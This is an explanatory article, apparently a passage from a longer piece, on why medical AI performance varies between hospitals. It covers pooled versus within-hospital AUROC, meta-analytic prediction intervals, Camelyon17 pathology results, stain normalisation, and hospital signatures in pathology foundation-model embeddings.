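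The joint model's AUROC of 0.815 in Indiana should be compared with its within-hospital scores of 0.805 and 0.733, not with the pooled 0.931, because the Indiana score contains no cross-hospital pairs. By that comparison, performance did not drop. When Zech and colleagues added the Indiana images to the combined test set, the pooled AUROC even rose slightly, to 0.934. The Indiana images included few pneumonia cases, so they mostly added negatives that the model could rank below the Mount Sinai cases.

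A doctor at Mount Sinai has no use for a model's ability to rank her patients above those at NIH. *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* (van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2014) argues that when a model supports decisions within a hospital, researchers should measure how well it ranks patients within that hospital. *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization* (2019) recommends a centre-adjusted AUROC, which averages the hospitals' own AUROCs, weighted by each hospital's share of the positives. For the joint pneumonia model, it is 0.80. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) likewise computes an AUROC for each group of patients and combines these scores, because pooling the patients could reward a model for telling the groups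 apart. Both methods remove the cross-hospital pairs but still produce an average, so the pneumonia model's score of 0.80 doesn't show that its AUROC at NIH is only 0.733.

Cross-hospital pairs do matter if patients from different hospitals compete for the same resource, such as intensive care beds that a regional network assigns by risk score. Kallus and Zhou show that comparing AUROCs within groups can then miss a problem. They trained a model on data about criminal defendants to predict who would not reoffend. Its AUROCs were similar for the two groups, at 0.74 among Black defendants and 0.70 among white defendants. But it ranked a Black defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a white defendant who reoffended violently in only 60% of such pairs, compared with 81% when the groups were reversed.

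### Offsets and alert thresholds

Cross-hospital pairs can also make a model look worse than it is at any single hospital. This happens when the model gives systematically lower scores at one hospital, for instance because of a different scanner, but ranks the patients there just as well.

The 1,000 hypothetical patients in the first section had predicted risks of 50%, 10% and 2%, and the model's AUROC was 0.86. Suppose a second hospital has 1,000 patients just like them, but the model's predictions there are ten times too low, at 5%, 1% and 0.2%. The AUROC there is also 0.86, because the patients are ranked in the same order. When patients are compared across hospitals, a positive from the first outranks a negative from the second in 99% of pairs, but a positive from the second outranks a negative from the first in only 53%. These two kinds of pair and the pairs within each hospital are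 equally common, so the pooled AUROC is the average of the four figures, 0.81, which is lower than the score at either hospital.

The direction of the effect depends on which hospital has more of the positives. If 80% of them came from the second hospital and the negatives remained evenly split, the pooled AUROC would fall to 0.74. If 80% came from the first, it would rise to 0.88. In both cases, the model would still score 0.86 at each hospital.

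*Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) calls this the "AUC paradox" and explores it in simulations with two datasets. A larger offset between the datasets' scores required a larger difference in prevalence before the pooled AUROC reached the AUROC within each dataset. A developer who sees a low pooled AUROC may therefore have a model that ranks patients well at every hospital but needs its scores put on a common scale.

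An offset does more direct harm when all the hospitals use one alert threshold. In the example, a threshold of 30% gives a sensitivity of 70% at the first hospital and 0% at the second, where no patient's score exceeds 5%. The pooled sensitivity is 35%, which is far from the figure at either hospital. Lowering the threshold to 4% raises the sensitivity to 86% at the first hospital and 70% at the second, with specificities of 76% and 92%. The AUROC is 0.86 at both hospitals, so it does not reveal the problem.

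*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that the best threshold for one piece of breast cancer software was 16 on Philips machines, 30 on GE machines and 37 on Siemens machines. The software flagged 18.6% of mammograms with one general threshold and 12.7% with a separate threshold for each device. With the separate thresholds, it caught four cancers it had missed with the general one and missed two it had caught, so the overall detection rate hardly changed. A threshold that is best for one set of images usually does somewhat worse on new ones, so the drop in flagged mammograms may be smaller in routine use.

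### Averages across studies

A meta-analysis usually averages the AUROCs of separate studies without pooling their patients, which avoids cross-hospital pairs. But people can easily mistake the average for the performance a new hospital should expect.

*Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* (Lei, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 84 studies of models that predict which sepsis patients will die. Only 18 included an external test. One of those tested its model on three populations, so there were 20 estimates to combine. The average AUROC was 0.794 (95% confidence interval 0.755 to 0.834), but the individual external tests ranged from 0.618 to 0.973.

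Lei and colleagues used a random-effects model, which assumes that each study has its own true AUROC and that these values vary around a mean. The observed AUROCs vary more than the true ones because each study has a limited number of patients. I², the share of the total variation that comes from real differences between studies rather than chance, was 96%. Because I² is a proportion, it doesn't measure how far apart the true AUROCs are, and it can be high even when the differences are small if the studies are very large.

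The confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the mean. More studies would narrow it, but the hospitals would still differ as much as before. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) warns that reporting only the mean and its confidence interval hides these differences and can lead to overconfident conclusions.

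A prediction interval estimates the range in which the true AUROC of a new, similar study would fall. Snell, Hua and colleagues (2016), in *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance*, give the usual formula:

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the mean, the only source of uncertainty in the confidence interval. τ is the standard deviation of the true AUROCs across studies, and it does not shrink towards zero as studies accumulate. The multiplier t comes from the t-distribution with two fewer degrees of freedom than there are studies, because τ is itself an estimate.

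The text of the sepsis review doesn't report a prediction interval, but its results are enough to calculate a rough one. The width of the confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.020. When studies differ this much, a random-effects analysis gives them similar weights, so the standard deviation across the 20 estimates must be about 0.020 × √20, or 0.09. Nearly all of that variation is real, since I² is 96%. With a t value of 2.1, the prediction interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.98, a range that extends from barely better than chance to almost perfect.

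The studies tested different models on different populations, and some predicted death in hospital while others predicted death within 28 or 30 days. The interval therefore reflects differences between models and tasks as well as between hospitals. Restricting the analysis to studies that used the current definition of sepsis barely changed the mean, from 0.794 to 0.803. Where a study did not name a main model, Lei and colleagues chose its best-performing one, which may have made the average too high. They describe 0.794 as a broad summary that does not apply to every sepsis population. *Interpreting predictive performance in AI-based CCTA adipose-tissue models*, a comment on AI for heart scans, likewise notes that a pooled AUROC estimates the mean of a distribution, which may not match the performance of any particular model in a particular setting.

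A single model's performance can vary widely between hospitals. Van Klaveren and colleagues fitted a model that predicts death after a head injury to data from 2,081 patients at 35 European hospitals. They measured performance with the c-index, a version of the AUROC that also accounts for when patients died. It was 0.80 over all pairs of patients. Within hospitals it averaged 0.77, with a 95% prediction interval of 0.60 to 0.95, even though the model had been trained on data from these same hospitals. When they instead assumed that all hospitals shared a single true value, the average ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 depending on how they weighted the hospitals. One hospital had 494 of the patients and another had 107 of the 553 deaths, so a few large hospitals could largely determine the result.

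*COMBIO* (2026) reports a narrower spread for a formula that uses routine blood tests to predict death, tested at 112 hospitals in the eICU database of American intensive care patients. The average AUROC was 0.704 (confidence interval 0.696 to 0.711). But a quarter of the hospitals scored below 0.674 and another quarter above 0.725, so at least half were outside the confidence interval. Some of this scatter was chance, since I² was 55%.

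Researchers can also estimate how likely a model is to meet a chosen standard in a new population. Snell and colleagues required a discrimination score, similar to AUROC, of at least 0.7 and a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1, where 1 means that the predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too close together. For a model that predicts death from breast cancer, the probability of meeting both requirements was 0.22, rising to 0.67 if researchers first re-estimated the baseline risk in the new population. For a model that diagnoses blood clots in the leg, the probability was only 0.03 even after such an adjustment, even though its overall calibration was excellent on average and its average discrimination score was 0.69, just below the required value.

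Prediction intervals are themselves uncertain. Mátrai and colleagues simulated meta-analyses of 3 to 100 studies and found that, with few studies, the share of true values inside the interval varied a great deal from one meta-analysis to the next. A 95% prediction interval covers 95% of true values only on average over many meta-analyses, so a single published interval may cover considerably fewer. The interval is also reliable only if the new setting resembles those already studied, so a hospital with an unusual patient mix or different equipment could fall outside it even if the calculation is correct.

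## Tumour detection in Camelyon17, hospital by hospital

Camelyon17 covers only five hospitals, so researchers can examine each one instead of relying on an average. The dataset consists of 1,000 digitised microscope slides of lymph nodes from patients with breast cancer. *nnMIL* (2025), a study of slide classification, names the five sources: Radboud University Medical Center and Canisius-Wilhelmina Hospital in Nijmegen, University Medical Center Utrecht, Rijnstate Hospital in Arnhem, and the Laboratory of Pathology East-Netherlands in Hengelo. In the original Camelyon17 challenge, participants had to stage each patient's cancer using all of that patient's slides. Koh and colleagues replaced this with a simpler task for studying differences between hospitals.

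### Slides, patches and hospitals

Pathologists had outlined the tumours on 50 of the slides, ten from each hospital. Koh and colleagues shrank these slides to a quarter of their original width and height and cut them into patches of 96 by 96 pixels, each a little under a tenth of a millimetre wide. A patch counts as tumour if the pathologists marked at least one pixel of its central 32 by 32 region. It counts as normal if that region contains no tumour and at least 20% of it is normal tissue. The researchers kept 455,954 patches, made up of almost all the tumour patches and a random selection of the normal ones, so that half the patches from each hospital show tumour.

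Koh and colleagues' benchmark, Camelyon17-WILDS, uses three hospitals for training, a fourth for validation (choosing the model's settings and deciding when to stop training) and a fifth for testing. They chose the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive, so results there may be worse than at a typical new hospital.

In the public data, the hospitals are centres 0 to 4. According to *Evidence Field for Histopathology* (2026), the training hospitals are centres 0, 3 and 4. Tomar, Binder and Kleppe (2024), in *Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?*, report that these three used the same scanner and that centres 1 and 2 each used a different one. The patches from both held-out hospitals therefore come from scanners absent from the training data, and a drop in accuracy there combines the effects of a new hospital and a new scanner.

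### Accuracy on the WILDS split

Koh and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, the network design used in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, but without earlier training on photographs. They trained it ten times with different random seeds, which determine details such as the network's starting weights and the order of the training patches.

| Source of the patches | Slides | Patches | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
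|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals (patches left out of training) | 30 | 33,560 | 93.2% | 5.2 points |
| Validation hospital | 10 | 34,904 | 84.9% | 3.1 points |
| Test hospital | 10 | 85,054 | 70.3% | 6.4 points |

On average, the models misclassified about 7% of patches from the training hospitals and 30% of those from the test hospital, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

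The two higher scores are both somewhat inflated. The 33,560 internal patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so this is a weaker check than an internal test on new patients. The patches also overlap, and direct neighbours share two-thirds of their pixels. Part of the drop at the other hospitals may therefore come from new patients and slides, not from the change of hospital. The researchers stopped each training run when accuracy at the validation hospital was highest, which raises the score there. They found that this still led to better results at the test hospital than stopping according to internal accuracy.

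With ten runs, the average accuracy at the test hospital has a standard error of only 2 points. But a hospital would use just one trained model. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, about one model in six would score below 64% at the test hospital and one in six above 77%, even though all the models have the same design, settings and training data. Because of this variation, Koh and colleagues ask researchers who submit results for Camelyon17-WILDS to report ten seeds instead of the three they require for their other datasets.

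To check whether the test hospital's patches were simply harder to classify, the researchers moved one randomly chosen slide from that hospital into the training set and tested the new models on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% for the original models to 82.9%. The slide contained roughly 5,100 patches, about 6% of the test patches but less than 2% of the enlarged training set, so the increased amount of training data is unlikely to explain the gain. The 12-point gain is also about three times its standard error across seeds.

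Harder patches alone therefore cannot explain the drop, and a mismatch with the training data caused a substantial part of it. Because the control used only one slide from the test hospital, it doesn't show how much of the remaining gap to 93.2% is due to harder patches, and a different slide might have helped more or less. The new models varied even more than the original ones, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points.

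### Equal scores inside, different scores outside

Koh and colleagues changed only the seed between runs. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) also compared many model designs in *Accuracy on the Line*, training 461 models on Camelyon17-WILDS. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the test hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to about 95%.

Developers usually compare candidate models on internal data and keep the one with the highest score. This works if the models that do better internally also do better elsewhere. Miller and colleagues found that they do on many datasets. Among models trained to identify land use in satellite images and tested on images from later years, internal accuracy explained 98% of the variation in external accuracy (an R² of 0.98, after rescaling both accuracies). On Camelyon17-WILDS, it explained only 40%. A developer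 choosing among several models with 95% internal accuracy could therefore pick one that is useless at the test hospital.

Results can vary this much because a network might reach 95% at the training hospitals either by recognising the shape of the cells or by relying on a shortcut, such as a certain shade of stain. The shortcut fails where the slides have different colours.

Miller and colleagues looked for the source of the variation by changing how they trained the models. They also averaged each model's accuracy over ten seeds to see how much of the variation came from randomness in training.

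| Training method | R², single runs | R², averages of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Stopped by accuracy at the validation hospital | not reported | 0.46 |
| Stopped by internal accuracy | not reported | 0.77 |
| Network first trained on everyday photographs | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Random colour changes to the training patches | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Averaging across seeds hardly changed the result of standard training, so differences between seeds cannot be the whole explanation. Some network designs consistently did better than others at the test hospital despite similar internal scores. Starting from a network already trained on everyday photographs did not strengthen the link between internal and test-hospital scores either.

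Stopping training based on internal accuracy strengthened the link between internal and external accuracy, for reasons the researchers could not explain. A stronger link makes external accuracy more predictable, but not necessarily higher. Koh and colleagues had obtained better test results by using the validation hospital instead.

Random colour changes had the largest effect. They raised average accuracy at the test hospital and reduced its variation, which suggests that much of the variation came from how the models handled colour. Accuracy there still differed considerably between single runs. Nearly all the models trained this way had high internal accuracy, so the close relation might not hold for models with lower internal accuracy.

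Another possible explanation is that patches from the same slide are similar. The 85,054 test patches come from ten slides, and patches from one slide show the same lymph node with the same stain. If two models handle the colour of one slide differently, thousands of their predictions can differ at once. If the patches were independent, chance would shift a measured accuracy of 70% by only about 0.2 points.

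Miller and colleagues simulated this with photographs of airplanes and cats. They filled a test set of 10,000 images with altered copies of a small number of originals. Internal accuracy predicted accuracy on a second dataset poorly when there were only one or two originals per class, but well when there were hundreds. The R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94 between the conditions they compared. Building the training set from a few originals weakened the relation much less, with an R² of 0.89 for two originals per class. The simulation shows that repetitive test data can produce this kind of spread, but not how much of the spread in Camelyon17 it caused.

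If similar patches are a large part of the explanation, models would differ less when tested on several hundred slides from the same hospital. This explanation is also compatible with the effect of colour, since a colour-sensitive model may fail on every patch of an unusually stained slide.

### Training at one hospital at a time

The WILDS split uses one combination of training and test hospitals. Tomar and colleagues trained models at each of the five centres in turn and tested them on the other four. They used a ResNet-50, another common image network, already trained on everyday photographs. They kept each patient's patches together in either the training or the internal validation data, which avoids the overlap in the WILDS split. They trained ten models for each centre and method, and the table gives the models' average accuracy on the other four centres combined.

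| Training centre | Scanner | Standard training | Random colour changes and blur | Colour changes, blur and nuclear masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Shared with 3 and 4 | 72.8% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| 1 | Own | 65.9% | 78.9% | 92.2% |
| 2 | Own | 64.1% | 89.3% | 92.9% |
| 3 | Shared with 0 and 4 | 55.0% | 74.8% | 90.4% |
| 4 | Shared with 0 and 3 | 53.8% | 91.3% | 91.7% |

With standard training, the models from centres 3 and 4 did little better than chance at the other hospitals. Those from centre 0 did best, but still misclassified more than a quarter of the patches. The reported variation among the ten models from each centre was 1.3 to 3.7 points, much less than the 19-point difference between the best and worst centres.

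Models trained on slides from centre 3 or centre 4 performed worst, even though two of the four test hospitals in each case used the same scanner as the training hospital. Something else about the slides must have differed, and staining is an obvious candidate.

Each figure combines results from four hospitals, so it shows which training hospitals produced models that did poorly elsewhere, but not where those models failed. A model trained at centre 4 might have worked at one hospital and failed at the other three. But with an overall accuracy of 54%, it could hardly have done well at any hospital with a large share of the patches unless its accuracy was below 50% at another.

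When the researchers used the same slides but added random colour changes and blur during training, accuracy for centre 4 rose by 37.5 points, to 91.3%. Its slides therefore contained enough information to learn the task, and the standard models had learned something that did not transfer. Centres 1 and 3 improved less and stayed below 80%.

The last column shows results with an added method that directs the network towards the cell nuclei. Their shape and arrangement change in cancer but depend less on the laboratory than colour does. During training, the network also receives a mask of each patch, a black-and-white image showing only the outlines of the nuclei. The training penalises differences between the network's internal descriptions of the patch and the mask. At a new hospital, the network uses only the patch. Accuracy was between 90% and 93% whichever centre supplied the training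 data, so even the data from centres 1 and 3 were enough to train a model that works elsewhere.

### Results with pathology foundation models

The networks in these studies were trained on a few dozen slides at most, while pathology foundation models have been trained on as many as 3.1 million. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, tested eight foundation models on the five Camelyon17 hospitals, which form 20 ordered pairs of a training hospital and a test hospital. For each pair, Koyun used each foundation model to turn patches into embeddings, trained a simple classifier on up to 14,000 patches from the training hospital, and tested it on patches from the test hospital.

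With the full training sets, the average AUROC at the new hospital ranged from 0.885 for CLIP, a general image model included for comparison, to 0.996 for Virchow2, a pathology model. Koyun repeated the tests with smaller training sets, down to 140 patches. Averaged over all training set sizes, CLIP scored below 0.85 on eight of the 20 hospital pairs. The other seven models averaged between 0.966 and 0.995, and none scored below 0.85 on any pair. Averaged over all the models, the test hospitals' AUROCs had a standard deviation of only 0.008, and no single hospital stood out as a failure.

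The best pathology models have almost closed the gap between these five hospitals in ranking patches, even though each classifier was trained on data from only one hospital, compared with three for the WILDS models. Since an AUROC cannot exceed 1, moving to a new hospital can have lowered Virchow2's AUROC by at most 0.004 on average.

These AUROCs are not directly comparable with the 70.3% accuracy that Koh and colleagues reported. If the scores of tumour and normal patches form two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.996 corresponds to an accuracy of about 97% at the best possible threshold, and 0.885 to about 80%. A model that keeps its original threshold at a new hospital may be less accurate than this.

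In Koyun's study, average calibration error varied more between test hospitals (standard deviation 0.043) than between training hospitals (0.020), so calibration depended more on where a classifier was used than on where it was trained. More training patches usually improved calibration at the new hospital, but they worsened it in eight of CLIP's 20 pairs of training and test hospitals and in two of the 140 pairs for the other models. The study is a single-author preprint that used one type of classifier, and the calibration results depend on that classifier's settings.

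*Aligning Cellular Sheaves with Classifier Attention for Interpretable Weakly-Supervised Pathology Localization* (2026) points the same way. It describes a model trained on Camelyon16, the predecessor of Camelyon17, to locate tumours within slides. The model's average AUROC within a slide was 0.953 on Camelyon16 and, without retraining, 0.955 on 44 tumour slides from Camelyon17. The paper describes the hospitals behind the two datasets as distinct, but *nnMIL* lists Radboud and Utrecht as sources of both, so the test was only partly external. AUROC within a slide is also unaffected by shifts in scores between slides or hospitals. The standard deviation across the Camelyon17 slides was 0.099, so the model must have done much worse than average on some of them.

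Foundation models still encode where an image comes from. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) tested whether models could pick which of two tissue images was more similar to a reference image. Every model was less accurate when the correct match came from a different institution than the reference, both on Camelyon16 and on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large collection of cancer slides. On TCGA, the pathology models' accuracy fell from 63–69% to 18–44%. Guessing would give 50%, so most likely the models often chose the wrong image because it came from the same institution as the reference.

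This is compatible with Koyun's high scores, because a classifier trained to detect tumours can give little weight to the features that carry the site signature. In Camelyon17-WILDS, tumour is also equally common at every hospital by design, so recognising the hospital does not help the classifier predict tumour.

### From patches to patients

Ten slides are a small sample of a hospital's work, and tumour is unevenly distributed among them. Koyun calculated that assigning whole slides to the training, validation and test sets would have left the share of tumour patches ranging from 0.1% to 83%, and therefore divided the patches at random. So a hospital's result can depend heavily on a few tumours. If a model does badly at one centre, ten slides are too few to tell whether the cause is the laboratory's usual practices or something unusual about those patients.

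The equal numbers of tumour and normal patches also make the scores look better than they would in practice. Suppose a model's sensitivity and specificity are both 93%. On balanced data, its PPV is also 93%. If only 1% of the patches at a hospital contained tumour, the PPV would be 12%.

Patch accuracy is only loosely related to what a pathologist has to decide, which is whether a patient's cancer has spread and how far. A model can miss many patches inside a large tumour without changing the diagnosis, but missing a few can matter if they are the only sign that the cancer has spread. At a specificity of 93%, a model would also raise about 350 false alarms on a healthy slide with 5,000 patches, so software for whole slides has to combine the patch scores in some way. Two models with the same patch accuracy at a hospital could therefore differ in how many patients they classify correctly.

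A patch counts as tumour if even one pixel in its central region is marked as tumour, so a small difference in where a pathologist draws the edge of a tumour can change the labels of patches along it.

All five hospitals are also in one country, and all the slides show lymph nodes. Tomar and colleagues also tested their models on slides of primary breast tumours from TCGA. The average accuracy of the models trained with colour changes and blur fell from 85.5% at the other Camelyon17 centres to 71.7% on the TCGA slides. With the nuclear masks, it fell from 91.8% to 78.8%. Tomar and colleagues suggest that different annotation practices may be partly responsible, but the tissue also differs. Epithelial cells, the type from which most breast cancers arise, are almost certainly tumour when they appear in a lymph node, but in the breast they can be healthy. A model that learned to detect these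 cells would do well at every Camelyon17 hospital but raise false alarms on healthy breast tissue.

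## How staining and scanning differ between laboratories

Models trained on images from Camelyon17 centres with the same scanner still varied greatly in how well they worked on images from other centres, so more than the scanner must differ between laboratories. Each laboratory has its own way of carrying out the several steps that turn a tissue sample into an image file.

### From tissue to image file

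The first step is fixation, which stops the tissue from decaying. Laboratories usually soak the sample in formalin and then embed it in paraffin wax, but they freeze it when a surgeon needs an answer during an operation. Freezing can form ice crystals that leave small holes in the tissue, while formalin and wax shrink it. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) notes that each method leaves its own artefacts in the image.

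A technician then cuts the sample into sections a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. A thicker section holds more material for the stain to colour, so it looks darker, and more of its nuclei overlap. A worn blade can also leave streaks.

Unstained tissue is almost transparent, so pathologists colour it with two stains, known together as H&E. Haematoxylin colours the nuclei blue-purple, and eosin colours most of the rest pink. The colours depend on each stain's recipe and how long the laboratory applies it, so one laboratory's slides can be mostly purple and another's mostly pink.

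The scanner photographs the slide through a microscope lens. Scanners differ in their lamps, sensors, focus, resolution and colour processing. Software then compresses the image, usually as a JPEG, which saves space by discarding fine detail. Strong compression smooths the texture inside nuclei and can leave faint edges between blocks of pixels.

### How stains change pixel values

A simple optical model shows how much staining alone can change an image. Let I0 be the light that would reach the sensor through empty glass, and I the light that reaches it through the tissue. The optical density, or absorbance, is:

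OD = −log10(I / I0)

At an OD of 1, a tenth of the light gets through, and at an OD of 2, a hundredth. The logarithm is useful because absorbances add up. Each stain contributes in proportion to its amount, so a pixel with an amount h of haematoxylin and an amount e of eosin has this absorbance in colour channel c (red, green or blue):

OD_c = h × H_c + e × E_c

H_c and E_c are the absorbances of one unit of each stain in that channel.

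Suppose the haematoxylin in a nucleus has an absorbance of 0.65 in the red channel. About 22% of the red light gets through, which gives a pixel value of 57 on a scale where empty glass is 255. A second laboratory leaves the same tissue in the stain for longer, and the nucleus takes up 40% more. Its absorbance rises to 0.91, only 12% of the light gets through, and the pixel value falls to 31. With illustrative values for the other two channels, the nucleus changes as follows:

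| Channel | OD, first laboratory | Pixel value | OD, second laboratory | Pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.65 | 57 | 0.91 | 31 |
| Green | 0.70 | 51 | 0.98 | 27 |
| Blue | 0.29 | 131 | 0.41 | 100 |

The tissue is identical, but the nucleus is now darker and a stronger blue, because the red and green values fell by almost half and the blue value by less than a quarter. Dividing every absorbance by 1.4 would restore the original colours, but brightening the whole image by one factor would not. A 40% thicker section would have the same effect as the longer staining. Scanners adjust colours before saving the image, so these calculations are only approximate.

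### Stain normalisation

Stain normalisation recolours slide images to match a common reference before analysis. Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Pathology Feature Extractors for Whole Slide Image Classification*, describe it as standard practice for over two decades and name the method that Macenko and colleagues published in 2009 as the most widely adopted. It works like this:

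1. Convert every pixel to its three optical densities and discard the nearly transparent pixels, which are mostly background.
2. Treat each remaining pixel as a point in a space whose axes are the red, green and blue densities. With only two stains, the points lie close to a plane, which the method finds from the two main directions in which the points vary.
3. Project the points onto the plane and measure the angle of each one. Pixels with only haematoxylin lie at one end of the range, pixels with only eosin lie at the other, and mixtures fall in between. The angles near the two ends, typically the 1st and 99th percentiles, give the colours of the two pure stains.
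4. Use these colours to solve the equation above for h and e in every pixel.
5. Rescale the amounts of each stain so that a high percentile, typically the 99th, matches the reference slide.
6. Combine the rescaled amounts with the reference slide's stain colours and convert the result back to pixel values.

If the first laboratory's slide is the reference, the fifth step divides the second laboratory's haematoxylin by 1.4 and the nucleus returns to its original colour. But the method rescales a dark slide in the same way whatever made it dark. A slide full of dense tumour nuclei also contains a lot of haematoxylin, and rescaling removes part of that difference too. The method also recolours every pixel by the same rule, so it cannot sharpen a blurred scan or restore detail lost in compression.

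Evidence that normalisation helps comes mostly from older networks. Boschman and colleagues, cited by Wölflein and colleagues, compared eight normalisation methods and concluded that normalisation can improve the classification of slides from external datasets. They classified each patch separately and then took a majority vote, without the large pathology models now in use.

### Colour augmentation

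Colour augmentation changes the training images and leaves new slides unaltered. Each time the network trains on a patch, software randomly changes the patch's colours, for instance by raising or lowering the amount of each stain by up to 20%. A particular shade then no longer predicts the label reliably, so the network has to rely on other features. The augmentation is targeted if it varies only features that differ between hospitals for reasons unrelated to the disease, such as staining, and leaves cell shapes unchanged.

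On Camelyon17, Tomar and colleagues used random colour changes and blur to raise average accuracy at the other centres from 62.3% to 85.5%, although models trained on data from two of the five centres stayed below 80%. Augmentation helps only with the kinds of variation that developers think to include. If colour carries diagnostic information, varying it can also teach the network to ignore that information.

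### Hospital signatures in The Cancer Genome Atlas

Howard and colleagues tested whether normalisation removes the site signature from slides in TCGA, which holds more than 20,000 slide images from many hospitals. For each of six types of cancer, they trained networks to identify the hospital that had submitted each slide. The average AUROC for telling one hospital from the rest ranged from 0.964 for squamous cell lung cancer to 0.998 for clear cell kidney cancer. A network given only clinical characteristics, such as age and tumour stage, averaged 0.623, so recorded differences between patients explain little of the image networks' performance.

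Normalisation made the hospitals only somewhat harder to identify. The average AUROC stayed above 0.850 for every method and every type of cancer. Converting the images to greyscale lowered it most.

To see which differences remained after normalisation, the researchers compared image statistics for colour, such as the average and spread of the red values, and for texture, meaning how often particular brightness values occur next to each other. In breast cancer slides, normalisation reduced some of the colour differences between hospitals, but every texture measure still differed more than any colour measure. This is as expected, because normalisation recolours pixels without changing how they are arranged. Howard and colleagues warn against simply normalising the texture as well, because texture is closely tied to the biology of the tumour.

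They nevertheless consider staining a primary cause of the signature. Average colours still differed between hospitals after normalisation, and their network arranged the breast cancer slides along a gradient from mostly haematoxylin to mostly eosin. They also took 69 breast cancer slides from a single hospital, simulated a staining change in 23 of them, and trained a network to find the altered slides. Its AUROC was 1.00, and still 0.934 after greyscale conversion, so an artificial change in staining can remain detectable after normalisation. The share of each cause is unknown, however, because they did not test scanners or compression separately, and they mention other work in which JPEG quality strongly affected classification in TCGA.

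To find out whether models use the signature, Howard and colleagues trained them to predict 58 characteristics of tumours and patients, using two versions of cross-validation. In cross-validation, researchers divide the data into parts, train on all but one, test on the remaining part, and repeat this for each part. In the standard version, slides from one hospital could be in both the training and the test data. In the other, which they call preserved-site cross-validation, all slides from a hospital stayed in the same part, so every test was external.

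Keeping each hospital's data together lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 characteristics that the models could predict in the standard test, 51 had lower scores, and 20 were no longer detectable. Macenko normalisation reduced the undetectable share from 36% to 17.5%, so it helped somewhat, although it did not remove the signature.

The losses depended on what the models predicted. Predictions of tumour grade and subtype, which pathologists can see under a microscope, were mostly unaffected. The AUROC for predicting the ancestry of breast cancer patients fell from 0.798 to 0.507, close to chance. Ancestry varies greatly between hospitals, so a model that recognises the hospital can guess a patient's ancestry without any information from the tumour. Some of the smaller losses may have other causes, since a real association between tissue and outcome that exists at only one hospital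 would also disappear in this test.

### The robustness index

Howard and colleagues worked with networks each trained for a single task. Researchers have since looked for the same signatures in the embeddings of pathology foundation models. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed a robustness index that measures how strongly the embeddings reflect cancer type relative to hospital. For each patch, they find its 50 nearest neighbours, the patches with the most similar embeddings. Across all patches, they then divide the total number of neighbours with the same cancer type by the total number from the same hospital.

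Take a hypothetical patch of breast cancer from hospital A and its ten nearest neighbours:

| Type of cancer | Hospital | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | A | 4 |
| Breast | Another | 2 |
| Another | A | 3 |
| Another | Another | 1 |

Six neighbours show the same type of cancer as the patch and seven come from the same hospital, so the index for this neighbourhood is 6/7, or 0.86. A value above 1 means that the type of cancer affects which patches are close together more than the hospital does.

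De Jong and colleagues computed the index for ten foundation models on 2,000 TCGA patches from five cancer types and five tissue sources. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI scored 0.88 and Phikon-v2 0.74. A random arrangement of these patches would also score about 1, because each patch shares its cancer type with about 21% of the patches and its hospital with about the same percentage. A score of 1 therefore indicates a balance between cancer type and hospital, and doesn't show that a model is good.

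A simple classifier could identify the hospital from the embeddings with 93% to 99% accuracy. This hospital signature also contributed to errors. The researchers classified patches by a vote among their nearest neighbours and examined cases where breast and colon cancer were confused. If the hospital had no influence, a fifth of the misleading neighbours would have come from the patch's own hospital. The share was higher for every model, and for Phikon-v2, the closest misleading neighbours came from the same hospital in more than 95% of cases.

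Unlike a vote among neighbours, a trained classifier might learn to ignore the parts of an embedding that carry the signature. De Jong and colleagues checked this with logistic regression, which gives each number in the embedding its own weight. It tended to fail on the same patches that the neighbour vote misclassified because of the hospital. This suggests the signature affected both methods, although some patches may be harder to classify by any method.

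Kömen and colleagues later included a modified index in PathoROB, a public benchmark for comparing pathology models. The index counts only neighbours that share either the tissue type or the hospital, but not both, because these separate the two influences. In the hypothetical neighbourhood, two share only the tissue type and three share only the hospital, so the modified index is 2/5, or 0.40. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the two kinds are equally common, so its values are not comparable with those of de Jong and colleagues.

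*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues tested 20 foundation models and found scores from 0.463 to 0.877. Models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.692). Kömen and colleagues then combined stain normalisation with batch correction, which adjusts the embeddings themselves to reduce differences between hospitals, but performance still dropped across hospitals.

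### Patches that an average conceals

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) object in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that the PathoROB index ignores many patches. On Camelyon data, the index uses each patch's 11 nearest neighbours but excludes those that share both its tissue type and its hospital, which most do. Only 10% to 46% of patches contributed to the score, depending on the model, so the score covered a different selection of patches for each model.

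Their alternative gives every patch a margin based on two distances:

margin = (b − a) / (b + a)

Here a is the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same tissue type from other hospitals, and b is the average distance to the five nearest patches with another tissue type from the same hospital. If a is 0.30 and b is 0.20, the margin is −0.20, so the hospital affects this patch's position more than the tissue type does.

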